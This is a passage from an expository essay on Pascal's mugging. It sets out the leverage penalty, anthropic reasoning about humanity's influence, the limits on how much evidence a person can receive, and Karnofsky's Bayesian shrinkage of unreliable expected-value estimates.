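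Suppose every agent lists the people whose fates she controls. Under these limits, the same name can appear at most 10 × 10 = 100 times across all the lists. In a world of *P* people, the lists therefore hold at most 100*P* names. An agent who controls the fates of *N* people has *N* names on her list, so there can be at most 100*P*/*N* such agents. The chance that a randomly chosen agent is one of them is at most 100/*N*, however many people the world contains.

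This is Markov's inequality again, applied to lists that average at most 100 names. The average is limited because whenever one person exerts influence, someone else receives it.

One commenter tried to get around the limit with a smaller benefit. In the example, a Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilization one after another. He offers perhaps one person in a billion the chance to pay five dollars to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. People with enormous influence would then be fairly common. But if each simulation holds a hundred billion people, it produces 100 such offers, and a typical later simulation would have something like 100 googolplex specks that depend on earlier decisions. A population of that size doesn't have enough eyes, or live long enough, to receive that many specks. Small benefits let more decisions affect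 the same people than Yudkowsky's limits do, but still not that many.

### Why the penalty needs a second penalty

The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself, as Yudkowsky shows with another mugging. The mugger offers to save *N* people for five dollars. The agent gives this a probability of 1/*N*, so paying would save one life in expectation, which is a bargain. She asks whether he would save *N*/500 people for a penny instead. She gives that a probability of 500/*N*, so the penny also buys one expected life, and she pays it.

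Her sums have a more general fault. If she treats every *N* this way, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Yudkowsky therefore keeps the complexity prior and multiplies it by the leverage penalty. For a hypothesis that takes *K* bits to state, and leaving out the factor of 100, the result is

π(*N*) = 2^(−*K*) / *N*

Multiplying by *N* leaves 2^(−*K*), and these contributions shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The evidence needed to act on the promise is now about *c* × 2^*K*, which has no factor of *N*, while the evidence needed to believe it is about *N* × 2^*K*.

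In the earlier example, the mugger promises a googol lives, the payment he asks for is worth one life, and the hypothesis is 400 bits long. Under the complexity prior alone, the agent needed 68 bits of evidence to act and 400 to believe. With the leverage penalty, she needs 400 to act and about 732 to believe. If the mugger raises his promise to a googolplex and this adds 30 bits to the hypothesis, she needs 430 bits to act, so he loses a little by exaggerating. She needs the extra 30 bits only because the hypothesis is more complicated. If the larger number were no harder to state, she would need no more evidence to act. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion makes the offer a billion times as valuable to her, whatever he has promised.

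A reader suggested that the leverage penalty might be a kind of complexity penalty. Picking out one person from *N* usually takes as many bits as specifying a typical number of that size, which again gives a prior of about 1/*N*. This would unify the two penalties but weaken the leverage penalty, because a special person, like a special number, can have a short description, such as "the one whom the Matrix Lord approached". The leverage penalty keeps its full strength only if the agent was equally likely to be anyone.

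Yudkowsky does assume this, and he asks what sort of reality would make his combined prior correct. His answer is a multiverse in which simpler universes have a larger share of existence, and each universe divides its share equally among its parts. Some readers complained that nobody could test such a theory. Others replied that he used it only to show that the two penalties are consistent, and he doesn't claim to know that reality is like this.

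### Humanity's own position

Yudkowsky uses a case he takes seriously to test whether a penalty this severe would forbid anyone from believing that human beings matter much. About 10^11 people have lived on Earth so far. The galaxies their descendants could reach contain about 10^80 atoms, which he uses as a very loose figure for the number of centuries of life those galaxies could support. If the people who have lived so far determine whether that future happens, they have extraordinary leverage.

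With 10^11 people sharing responsibility and at most ten occasions on which each fate turns, the counting argument gives a prior of

(10^11 × 10) / 10^80 = 10^(−68)

Overcoming that takes 68 × log₂ 10, or about 226 bits of evidence. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky gives the required likelihood ratio as 10^69, which leaves out the factor of ten and comes to about 229 bits.

He thinks ordinary life easily supplies this evidence. A person's eyes send her brain about a megabit every second, and if only 10^11 out of 10^80 life-centuries belong to creatures with organic bodies on Earth, she should be able to tell that she is one of them by looking around the room. As a commenter pointed out, a bit of sensory data isn't the same as a bit of evidence, and she would learn nothing from a megabit of static. Her experiences are strong evidence because almost nobody else in that long history would have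 them. If future people ran 10^20 simulations of her life for every real one, she would probably be in a simulation, and her expected influence would fall by a factor of about 10^20, though it would still be large.

The same calculation applies to people who think they have an unusually important job. Suppose only 10^4 people make a major contribution to a project that saves this future. Being one of them rather than any other early human is improbable by a further factor of 10^7, or about 23 bits. Nearly all of the improbability therefore lies in being an early human at all, and someone who rejects the claim that she has such a job as too grand should also have trouble believing that she lives on Earth. Yudkowsky also warns against modesty that no evidence can overcome. If she answers every argument for her importance by thinking that deluded people also find their arguments convincing,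 she can never overcome even a prior of one in a million.

However, his calculation assumes that the 10^80 life-centuries will exist and addresses only which of them the agent is living. In a second possible history, humanity dies out soon and only 10^11 life-centuries take place. A randomly chosen inhabitant of this short history is almost certain to have the experiences of an early human, whereas in the long history the chance is 10^(−69). The agent's experiences are therefore about 229 bits of evidence for the short history. If she gave the two histories equal probability beforehand, the expected number of life-centuries to come is now about 10^80 × 10^(−69) = 10^11, or roughly one for each person who has lived.

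This is a version of the doomsday argument, which treats our early place in history as a reason to expect that history to be short. A commenter exposed the same gap by imagining a universe in which computers of unlimited power run any number of happy minds, each of which sees a floating label saying that it is simulated. Someone who sees no label can be sure that she isn't one of these minds, and so seems able to claim enormous leverage without any penalty. The reply was that seeing no label might be evidence against living in such a universe, which would also bring in doomsday reasoning. Yudkowsky had already said he was worried about what his proposal might imply for such questions.

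### People who overhear the offer

The penalty depends on the agent's own influence, so it seems not to apply to other people. Suppose passers-by hear the stranger promise to save a googol lives if the woman in front of him pays. They have no influence over the outcome, so it seems they may believe him while she, who heard the same words, may not. The reader who raised this imagined some of them rushing forward to take her place, until the calmer ones realize that whoever does so will make the story incredible again.

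The best answer is that bystanders to a genuine offer are nearly as rare as the people who receive one. If twenty people overhear each offer, there are only twenty times as many bystanders as recipients, so a bystander's prior can be about twenty times higher, a difference of a little over 4 bits. Anyone close enough to interfere also has influence of her own, so the original counting argument applies to her directly.

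One participant illustrated this with a lottery on a planet with a vast population. Someone dressed as an official asks Catherine for her identity card so that she can collect the prize, but a few pranksters have been dressing up as officials and stealing people's cards. Suppose the planet has 10^30 people, the lottery has one winner, and pranksters approach one person in a billion. Pranksters then approach 10^21 people, while a real official approaches only one. Catherine should keep her card, and bystanders should agree, because they have no better evidence than she does.

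This reasoning works for a crowd in an alley. But if the stranger made his offer on a broadcast that everyone in the universe was watching, being a bystander would be normal, so a bystander could no longer doubt him on the grounds that her position was rare.

### One very long life

The counting argument also works only if the mugger's offer affects many people, and it doesn't have to. He can promise the agent herself *N* years of happiness, or threaten her with *N* years of pain. In one commenter's more physical version of the threat, a man says that he has an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship, and that he has discovered that the universe will last for 3^^^3 more years. Unless she gives him five dollars, he will tie her up in the ship for all that time.

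Yudkowsky's essay allows for a version of the penalty that counts events instead of people. A long life contains many moments, and only a few of them can come at a point in the chain of cause and effect that decides all the rest. So if a person really has *N* years ahead of her, it is a remarkable coincidence that she finds herself at the beginning. Another participant doubted that this reasoning applies to moments in a single life, because a person remembers her earlier years but not her later ones.

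The simple form of the reply gives the wrong answer for infants. Suppose half of all babies die within a year and the other half live to 80. A baby in its first year is either in the only year of a short life or in the first of 80 years of a long one. If being in the first year counted 80 to 1 against a long life, we should not expect the baby to grow old. But its chance of a long life is one half, because a year chosen at random is 80 times as likely to come from a long life as from a short one, and this cancels the 80 to 1 against. For the immortality drug, we have no population of known long lives to choose from, so whether the same cancellation applies is disputable.

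A third reply was that the story needs a ship whose chance of failure is around one in 3^^^3 per year, and that no amount of testing could establish this. That is true, but a claim can be impossible to verify without being correspondingly improbable. For example, a simple law of nature might make some process perfectly stable. Because the ship is so hard to test, the agent will never have much evidence for the threat, but this difficulty doesn't change her prior.

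### Rules that favour populous worlds

The most serious objection to the penalty rests on the cancellation in the example of the infants. Philosophers who study what people can infer from their own existence disagree about which of two rules to use. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if she were a random member of whatever population really exists. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats a world as more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains, because there are more chances for her to be one of them.

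The leverage penalty fits naturally with self-sampling, but self-indication seems at first to remove it. If a world has *N* inhabitants, the agent multiplies that world's prior probability by *N* for its population, then by 1/*N* for the chance of being the one person with the power to save the rest. The probability of the mugger's story returns to 2^(−*K*), and a googolplex of lives again overwhelms it. Self-indication removes the doomsday argument in the same way, since the probability of a long history is multiplied by 10^69 for its population and divided by the same factor for the rarity of early humans.

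But populous worlds also contain many frauds. Suppose one possible world has *N* people and a single genuine Matrix Lord, who approaches one of them. Another has *N* people and no Matrix Lords, but ordinary fraudsters approach one person in 10^10, and this world is 10^30 times as probable as the first. Weighted by these probabilities, there are 10^20 × *N* fraudulent offers for each genuine one. The chance that an offer is genuine is therefore about 1 in 10^20 × *N*, and the expected payoff is 10^(−20) of a life. The probability again falls in proportion to *N*, but this argument doesn't assume that the agent is a random member of a fixed population.

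A critic of the penalty, writing on LessWrong after a 2017 reply to Yudkowsky, accepted this point and extended it. Suppose a world has *N*² people, and *N* of them meet genuine Matrix Lords who each control the fates of *N* others. Genuine offers then outweigh the frauds in the smaller world by a factor of *N*, apart from fixed differences in the priors, so the agent should pay. But a world of *N*² people could also have no Matrix Lords and proportionately more frauds, in which case she should refuse. Next comes a world of *N*³ people. The critic compares the result to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, whose total depends on where one stops. If the expected population is infinite, self-indication gives no definite probability that the mugger is honest.

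Both rules cause problems for someone who wants to use the penalty. Self-sampling preserves the penalty, but by the same reasoning, early humans should conclude that a long future is extremely unlikely. Under self-indication, they can believe in a long future, but they have a defense against the mugger only if something else keeps the expected population finite.

### Whether to give up the penalty and linear utility together

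The 2017 critic drew a more radical conclusion. The penalty matters only because Yudkowsky assumes that saving *N* lives is *N* times as good as saving one. The critic calls this assumption the linear utility hypothesis. He thinks that it poorly describes what people want, and that the penalty is an attempt to preserve it by distorting their beliefs.

To show that people don't really hold such beliefs, he imagines that the stranger has produced spectacular evidence of his powers. The stranger then adds that, if he is telling the truth about the lives, some unlikely but ordinary proposition is also true, such as that a certain outsider will win tomorrow's race. Most people would think they had learned something about the race, and might place a small bet at long odds. An agent who still gave the stranger's story a probability near 1/3^^^3 should ignore the tip. The test is clever but not decisive,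 because she might take the tip on the grounds that someone who can do such things probably knows a good deal about horses, even if he is lying about how many lives he can save.

His case against linear utility doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. He compares a future in which 10^100 people are certain to live long, happy lives with a gamble that gives a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble's expected value is 10^101 lives, ten times that of the safe option, but he expects almost everyone to refuse it. One reader replied that people misjudge the gamble because 10^100 and 10^102 look like 100 and 102. Another suggested that they count extinction as a loss beyond the absence of happy people. The critic answered that both populations could be made large enough to outweigh any fixed loss of that kind.

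Nobody has a reliable feeling for numbers like these, so the reader who blamed the notation has a point. But a person can write out both figures, see that one is a hundred times the other, and still think the gamble reckless, so the example does count against linear utility. It leaves the penalty untouched as a claim about how rare great influence is, since that claim could be true whatever anyone's preferences were.

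A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noticed that an agent would make the same choices if, instead of penalising the hypothesis that she can help *N* people, she cared 1/*N* as much about each person in a population of *N*. A 1/*N* chance of helping *N* people who each count fully has the same expected value as the certainty of helping *N* people who each count for 1/*N*. We therefore can't tell from her decisions about muggers whether she has an unusual belief about her own position or an unusual view of how much crowded worlds are worth. The counting argument is the only reason to prefer the first description.

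### Whether our own time is unusually influential

A less fantastic dispute depends on the same kind of prior. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history, a period in which humanity's choices will decide whether it survives. William MacAskill examined this idea in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), after posting an earlier version of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. The question matters in practice because a philanthropist who expects later generations to have better opportunities might do more good by investing her money for them than by spending it now.

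MacAskill argued from self-sampling that if a vast number of people will ever live, the chance that any particular person or century is the most influential is very small. Suppose humanity lasts for a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential. The prior probability that our century is the most influential is then one in a million. Raising it to 50% takes about 20 bits of evidence, and raising it to 10% takes about 17 bits, a likelihood ratio of 111,111. MacAskill doubted that the arguments for our importance are that strong. He added that influence seems to have grown over time as people have learned more, which suggests that it will continue to grow.

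The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that such a low prior would be hard to overcome, but he objected to the prior itself. He argued that when a range of possibilities extends indefinitely in one direction, one should give less probability to the more distant ones instead of choosing an endpoint and spreading the probability evenly. He also argued that some of the events that would make a century decisive can happen only once. If humanity destroys itself or permanently fixes its values, no later century can be decisive, so earlier centuries have a better chance of being decisive.

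Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the choice of prior can matter. For an event that hasn't occurred in *n* trials and has an entirely unknown rate, the rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will occur in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next one is 1 in 2,002. Reaching 10% then takes a likelihood ratio of about 222, or 8 bits. The change of prior removes about 9 of the 17 bits without adding any facts about the present century.

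Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, objected that MacAskill's prior gives almost no probability to a familiar story in which humanity passes through a few dangerous centuries and then becomes so safe that nobody ever has comparable influence again. MacAskill replied that we should start from a prior that treats everyone alike and then count our early position as evidence. This is reasonable, but it means we can conclude very little from a low prior until we have decided how strong that evidence is.

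Suppose that the decisive century must fall within the ten centuries in which people can destroy themselves but still live on only one planet, and that ours is one of the ten. Learning this raises the probability that ours is the decisive one from one in a million to one in ten, which takes the likelihood ratio of 111,111 that seemed so demanding. We can easily see that we have nuclear weapons and no settlements on other planets. It is harder to show that the decisive century must fall in such a period. Some people accept this because they think humanity will be much safer once it has spread out. Others expect advanced AI to fix the values that govern the rest of history, and think this could happen soon. If either view has even a one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability that we live in the decisive century is about 1%, ten thousand times the prior.

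## The most evidence a person can receive

Ordinary evidence can overcome MacAskill's prior of one in a million for the present century, but not a prior of one in a googolplex. Any experience that supports a claim could also result from a mistake, which limits how strongly it can support the claim.

### Trickery, hallucination and the ceiling

The probability of the evidence if the claim is true can't be greater than 1, so the likelihood ratio has a ceiling:

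*L* ≤ 1 / P(*E* | the claim is false)

An agent who seems to see a miracle might instead be watching a conjuror's trick, drugged, or dreaming. If she has one chance in a million of having the same experience in one of these ways, the experience has a likelihood ratio of at most a million, or about 20 bits, however astonishing it is. This limits the evidence itself, whereas the earlier bound *m*/P(*E*) limited the payoff she could expect after receiving it.

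*Littlewood’s Law and the Global Media* argues that 8 billion people produce enough hoaxes, delusions, coincidences and misunderstandings to fill the news with apparent miracles. Even a deception that affects only one person in a million affects 8,000 people, and everyone else can read about it.

Further observations may raise the limit only slowly, because a single cause can produce false versions of them all. Someone who hallucinates a hole in the sky may also hallucinate a crowd looking up at it. If half of such hallucinations include the crowd, seeing the crowd adds only one bit of evidence.

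In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky puts the most evidence a human brain could take in over a century at a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26), which he offers as an absurdly generous figure. He assumes that the brain receives a megabit per second and that each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. Those assumptions give a smaller maximum of about 10^(4 × 10^16), because a century of megabits comes to about 3 × 10^15 bits and each bit can contribute a likelihood ratio of at most about 10^12. The difference hardly matters, since both figures are far below a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100). Yudkowsky also expects exotic explanations to dominate well before the evidence reaches the limit, such as the possibility that the agent is a Boltzmann brain, a mind that formed by chance out of random particles.

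### How strong everyday evidence is

Evidence can be as strong as the library card's and still fall below the ceiling. In *strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu estimates that a listener gets about 24 bits of evidence just from hearing him say his name, which at most one person in a million shares.

A commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, explained why evidence of this kind has a limit. In his example, one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence in the name of a random victim. A licence in Xu's name then raises the probability that its holder is Xu from one in a million to about 99.9%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about a billion. More licences can't raise it further, because the thief could produce them too. Making a likely claim certain is therefore often harder than making an improbable claim likely.

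Another commenter replied to Xu that genuinely extraordinary claims usually have priors much lower than one in a million, which is the difficulty with muggers' promises. A listener who gets 24 bits of evidence from hearing a name would still need about 29 more to believe Bostrom's mugger. If the promise were a googolplex lives, the listener would still lack almost all the evidence needed.

Testimony is also less reliable on subjects that people find exciting. Hanson (2007), in *When Do Extraordinary Claims Give Extraordinary Evidence?*, argues that a surprising claim about a dull topic is usually strong evidence, because people rarely make one without good grounds. On interesting topics, they have reasons to exaggerate or play down what they know. In his model, an extraordinary claim is extraordinary evidence if the person making it makes few errors, but if that person is error-prone, the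 claim is more likely to be wrong than right. The errors grow exponentially with the number of people who pass the report along.

Yudkowsky thought the maxim was good advice for claims with a very low prior, whereas Hanson thought it was good advice for any subject on which people too readily claim more than their evidence supports. Hanson's *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* describes a forecaster who has an imperfect signal about the size of the next disaster and wants attention, but loses something if he is wrong. The listener lowers the forecaster's figure to allow for both his wish for attention and his errors. Because the model measures disasters on a logarithmic scale, the listener divides the claimed size by the same factor whether the forecaster predicts a thousand deaths or a billion. That is reasonable when the forecaster suffers for failed forecasts, but a mugger can promise a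 payoff large enough to outweigh any fixed factor.

### An agent who can't believe her eyes

Yudkowsky's title takes the word "Muggle" from the Harry Potter novels, where it means a person without magic. He uses it for an agent whose prior is so low that she can't respond properly to even the most spectacular evidence.

A man in an alley offers to save a googolplex lives if an agent gives him five dollars. She applies a leverage penalty, which puts her chance of being able to affect that many people at about one in a googolplex, so she refuses. The man's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky and shows him sitting at a keyboard, and people in the next street begin to scream.

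The agent still refuses, because a prior that low has much the same effect as a prior of zero. To reach even odds she would need more than 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence, which no human can receive. Her neurons could also rearrange themselves by chance and give her a false experience of anything he shows her, and the probability of that is well above one in a googolplex. She will believe that he is a Matrix Lord, but she remains certain that he is lying about the lives.

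A few days later, a colleague at the agent's physics institute brings her simple equations that account exactly for dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. She works out that if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run enough computation for a googolplex people. People alive now would then have influence over a googolplex lives, because they could prevent those lives by destroying themselves. She has ruled out such influence in advance, so she concludes that the equations must be wrong.

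Her colleague wonders whether the equations might be right but her actions so perfectly balanced that they don't affect the outcome. The agent replies that only about a hundred billion people have lived so far, so each person's share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion leaves 10^(10^100 − 13), which is no easier to believe.

This second case is more damaging than the first. Many people would be content to doubt a man in an alley whatever he did to the sky, but the equations are simple and well tested, and nobody is asking for money. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, an article on an explanatory website, counts a claim as extraordinary if it contains unsupported complexity or violates deep generalizations about how the world works, not merely because its consequences are important or sound extreme. The equations are ordinary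 by that standard, and the agent rejects them only because of what might follow from them.

She doesn't have to reject the physics, since the penalty applies to her own position. She could accept the equations and conclude that humanity will almost certainly die out before using them, or that she isn't one of the early humans on whom the future depends. But these beliefs are almost as strange, and she would hold them just as stubbornly.

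### Paying without believing

Yudkowsky later noticed that Bayes' rule offers a partial escape. Suppose the mugger promises *N* lives and the agent gives his promise a prior probability of 1/*N*. She then sees the sky split open, an event to which she would have given less than one chance in a billion that morning. If she treats the sight as evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion, her probability rises to a billion divided by *N*. Multiplying by *N* gives an expected benefit of a billion lives, so she hands over the five dollars.

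She still doesn't believe him. In Yudkowsky's version, she tells the mugger that the chance he is honest is too small for God to find with an electron microscope, and then pays. Under this penalty, the number he names doesn't change the value of his offer, so the limit on the evidence she can receive also limits that value. If her chance of being deceived is one in a million, no mugger's offer can be worth more than a million lives to her.

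This is more sensible than ignoring the sky, but Yudkowsky calls the reasoning "overly clever". He is nervous that she would pay while claiming such a tiny probability of doing any good.

The escape also leaves out the complexity penalty. Without that penalty, an agent who values a life at more than five dollars should have paid before the sky opened. If she could otherwise save a life for $5,000, five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. For her to refuse the bare offer but pay after billion-to-one evidence, the hypothesis must then take between about 10 and 40 bits to state. Forty bits is five characters of ordinary text, too few to describe another universe and its inhabitants.

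For a 400-bit hypothesis, as in the earlier examples, she needs about 390 bits of evidence to act, and she has received 30 from the sky. She should decide that she is hallucinating and keep her money, so the full prior makes her behave like the Muggle again.

### Revising the prior

Yudkowsky says he would pay, and would ask whether he could add another twenty dollars and make some further requests. He would do this because he had concluded that his old prior was wrong, rather than by multiplying that prior by the new evidence.

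If a claim is false, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 billion in its favour turns up by chance at most once in 10 billion tries. Someone who tested one false claim a day would wait about 27 million years to see it. So someone who sees such evidence for a claim she thought practically impossible should suspect that the evidence is weaker than it looks, or that she misjudged the claim's probability. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the odds against a hypothesis are a quadrillion to one, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of a billion in its favour. Updating mechanically would leave the odds at a million to one against. Yudkowsky would instead admit that he had been wrong about the quadrillion and listen to the mugger.

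The mugger replies by asking Yudkowsky to imagine the sky splitting open, and Yudkowsky agrees that he would then take the offer seriously. The mugger then argues that no human being can receive evidence stronger than 10^(10^26) to 1, so if that much evidence would be enough, Yudkowsky's present probability can't be far below 1/10^(10^26). Multiplying that probability by 3^^^3 lives still gives an enormous expected benefit, so he should pay now, without waiting for the sky to split open.

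Yudkowsky refuses and accepts that he is logically inconsistent. His defence is that nobody has unlimited computing power. Someone may give a mathematical theorem a probability of 50%, then read a lemma that makes the theorem obvious, and give the theorem and the lemma together 90%. A perfectly consistent reasoner would never consider two statements together more probable than one of them alone, but people who can't see every consequence of their axioms sometimes do. Yudkowsky thinks priors can change in a similar way, provided the mugger really produces the evidence and doesn't just ask him to imagine it.

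The analogy is only partly convincing. A lemma changes a mathematician's mind as soon as she understands it, and no event has to take place first. The mugger's target also learns something about her own beliefs when she is asked to imagine the sky opening. If she already knows that she would abandon her prior, she needs a reason to rely on it in the meantime, and Yudkowsky doesn't give much of one. He suggests building this kind of revision into an AI's design, but he admits he hasn't fully specified it and calls the whole problem wide open.

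### A mugger with no reason to cheat

A reply posted in 2017 agrees that one should refuse the mugger in the alley and pay him after he tears open the sky, but it bases this more on the mugger's motives than on his powers. Before the sky opens, any fraudster could tell the same story. Even afterward, the writer would think he was probably dreaming or hypnotized. But tearing open the sky must cost more than five dollars, and a man who can do it has easier ways of getting money, so the mugger no longer has an obvious reason to lie.

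On this view the agent is choosing a policy, and her policy affects how many such stories she hears. Muggers carry guns because people give money to a man with a gun. If people also paid men who pointed bananas at them, muggers would carry bananas. Unlike paying people who split the sky, paying anyone who names a large enough number invites fraud.

One commenter objected that all these costs belong to the ordinary world, and that the chance of saving 3^^^3 lives outweighs any number of five-dollar frauds unless the agent already considers the mugger's claim vastly improbable. The author answered that people in simulated worlds, and the Matrix Lords themselves, may reason as he does, so his policy affects them too. He also said that before meeting the mugger he gives a very low probability to genuine offers of this size. This amounts to a penalty on the prior, which he had called a crude hack.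 The argument from incentives is good advice about fraud, but once the payoff is large enough, it seems to work only with the penalty or something like it.

### When the argument for a tiny probability is wrong

Most people who misjudge a tiny probability will get no warning from the sky. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

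P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is therefore one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did occur, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

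An error could also mean that the report had overestimated the risk. But when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error raises the estimate.

One in a thousand is a modest estimate of the chance of serious error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. A paper can go wrong in its background theory, its model of the particular case or its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one kind of lithium.

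The same problem affected the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. An influential analysis put the risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this kind of reasoning. It relied on the Earth's long survival, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

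According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke at Oxford of even smaller probabilities, below 10^(−40). No single argument can be reliable enough to justify that number. Independent arguments help, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. Ord and colleagues praise Mangano's analysis for combining three arguments about black holes in this way.

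They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take such reports at face value, the estimate in their example only falls from about 10^(−6) to about 10^(−7).

### Why doubt can't raise every claim

A mugger could use this argument to ask whether anyone can be so sure he is lying. Nobody could make 3^^^3 statements of any kind and expect to be wrong only once. Yudkowsky agrees, but he denies that this raises the probability of any particular story. If it did, it would raise the probability of every other story too, and their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

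If human fallibility meant that no claim could have a probability below one in a million, each ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery would have at least that chance of winning, and the chances would add up to at least 10 instead of 1. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's similar remark that people who couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million couldn't run lotteries. He concludes that a hypothesis must meet some condition before an agent needs to worry that she has been overconfident about it, but he doesn't say what the condition is.

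This answers the general complaint that nobody can be that certain of anything, but not a specific doubt about the leverage penalty. An agent might be 99.9% sure that the penalty is correct and give the remaining 0.1% to a prior based on complexity alone. If the mugger's story is a hypothesis of 400 bits, her doubt gives it a probability of about 4 × 10^(−124). She can assign that much to the story, and suitable amounts to all its rivals, without the total exceeding 1. The doubt adds almost nothing to the offer's value if he promises a googol lives, but it outweighs everything else if he promises a googolplex. To be safe from him, she needs a finite expected payoff under every prior she takes seriously, including the ones she thinks are probably wrong.

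Allowing for mistakes in one's own estimates doesn't stop the mugger either. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, shows that it changes how much the mugger has to promise, but some promise is always large enough. In this sequel to Bostrom's story, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that he may misjudge the next mugger he meets. They first suppose that half of all muggers have a 10^(−16) chance of being honest, the other half have a 10^(−20) chance, and Pascal can only guess which kind he is facing. His guesses are uninformative, so the mugger's chance of being honest averages about 5 × 10^(−17) whichever kind Pascal guesses.

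Each mugger promises enough happy days to make the offer look worth one and a half times the wallet. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the offer is really worth only three quarters of the wallet, and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as many days to tempt him, and the offer is worth more than 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest.

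## Adjusting a reported estimate for its unreliability

Many people who promise enormous benefits are honest. A charity may sincerely report that it prevents a death for every hundred dollars it receives, based on a calculation whose inputs are mostly guesses. Its donors then have to decide how far to trust the estimate.

Holden Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors put too much trust in estimates of the good their money will do. He objected to a practice he called "explicit expected value", in which someone estimates the good done per dollar, admits that the figure is very rough, and acts on it anyway because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. By that reasoning, a man could let a child drown rather than ruin his $1,000 suit, on the wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would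 save two lives.

Karnofsky modeled his adjustment on BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. The site treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66 out of 5. Under that rule, three perfect reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews work as a prior, and real reviews outweigh them as they accumulate. A charity's estimate doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used variances instead.

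### The shrinkage formula

Let *v* be the true value of an action. The agent's prior for *v* is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², where 0 stands for the value of an average action. She then receives an estimate *x*, which equals *v* plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance *s*². By Bayes' rule, her posterior probability density for *v* is proportional to

exp(−*v*² / 2τ²) × exp(−(*x* − *v*)² / 2*s*²)

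The first factor is the prior, and the second measures how probable the estimate is if the true value is *v*. Multiplying two normal curves gives another normal curve, whose mean lies at its peak. At the peak, *v*/τ² = (*x* − *v*)/*s*², and solving for *v* gives

adjusted value = *x* × τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

The agent should halve the estimate if the error has the same standard deviation as the prior, and keep a tenth of it if the error's standard deviation is three times as large.

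A donor has reason to lower a high estimate even when it is unbiased. "Unbiased" means that repeated estimates of the same action would average out to its true value, but the donor needs to know the average true value of all the actions that get the same estimate. When the estimate is high, those actions include some excellent ones and a larger number of ordinary ones that were overestimated by chance.

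Donors who accept the formula can still disagree about the prior. David Barry, a reader of the essay, supposed that a charity saving a life for $100 would be in the top 5% of charities. On that assumption, a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and for about $260 if they differ by only a factor of ten.

### When the error grows with the claim

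Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. He set the prior's standard deviation at 1 and supposed that the estimate was so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*x*. The error then has a standard deviation of *x*, and the adjusted value is *x* / (1 + *x*²). The table compares this value with the adjusted values for errors of a fixed size.

| Estimate *x* | Error as large as the estimate | Error fixed at 1 | Error fixed at 10 |
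|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 9.9 |

When the error is as large as the estimate, the adjusted value peaks at *x* = 1, and beyond that point a bigger claim is worth less. Karnofsky thinks this is right, and that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, which should carry more weight than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

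He contrasts this with a flat discount. Someone who gives an estimate a 0.01% chance of being right may feel very cautious, but she still values an estimate of a million at 100, while under his formula it is worth one millionth.

With a fixed error, however, the adjusted value grows in proportion to the estimate, so the mugger can win by naming a larger number. Shrinkage stops him only if the error also grows fast enough as the estimate rises. If the error's variance grows in proportion to the estimate (*s*² = *x*), the adjusted value is *x* / (1 + *x*), which levels off at 1. The adjusted value falls only if the variance grows faster than the estimate.

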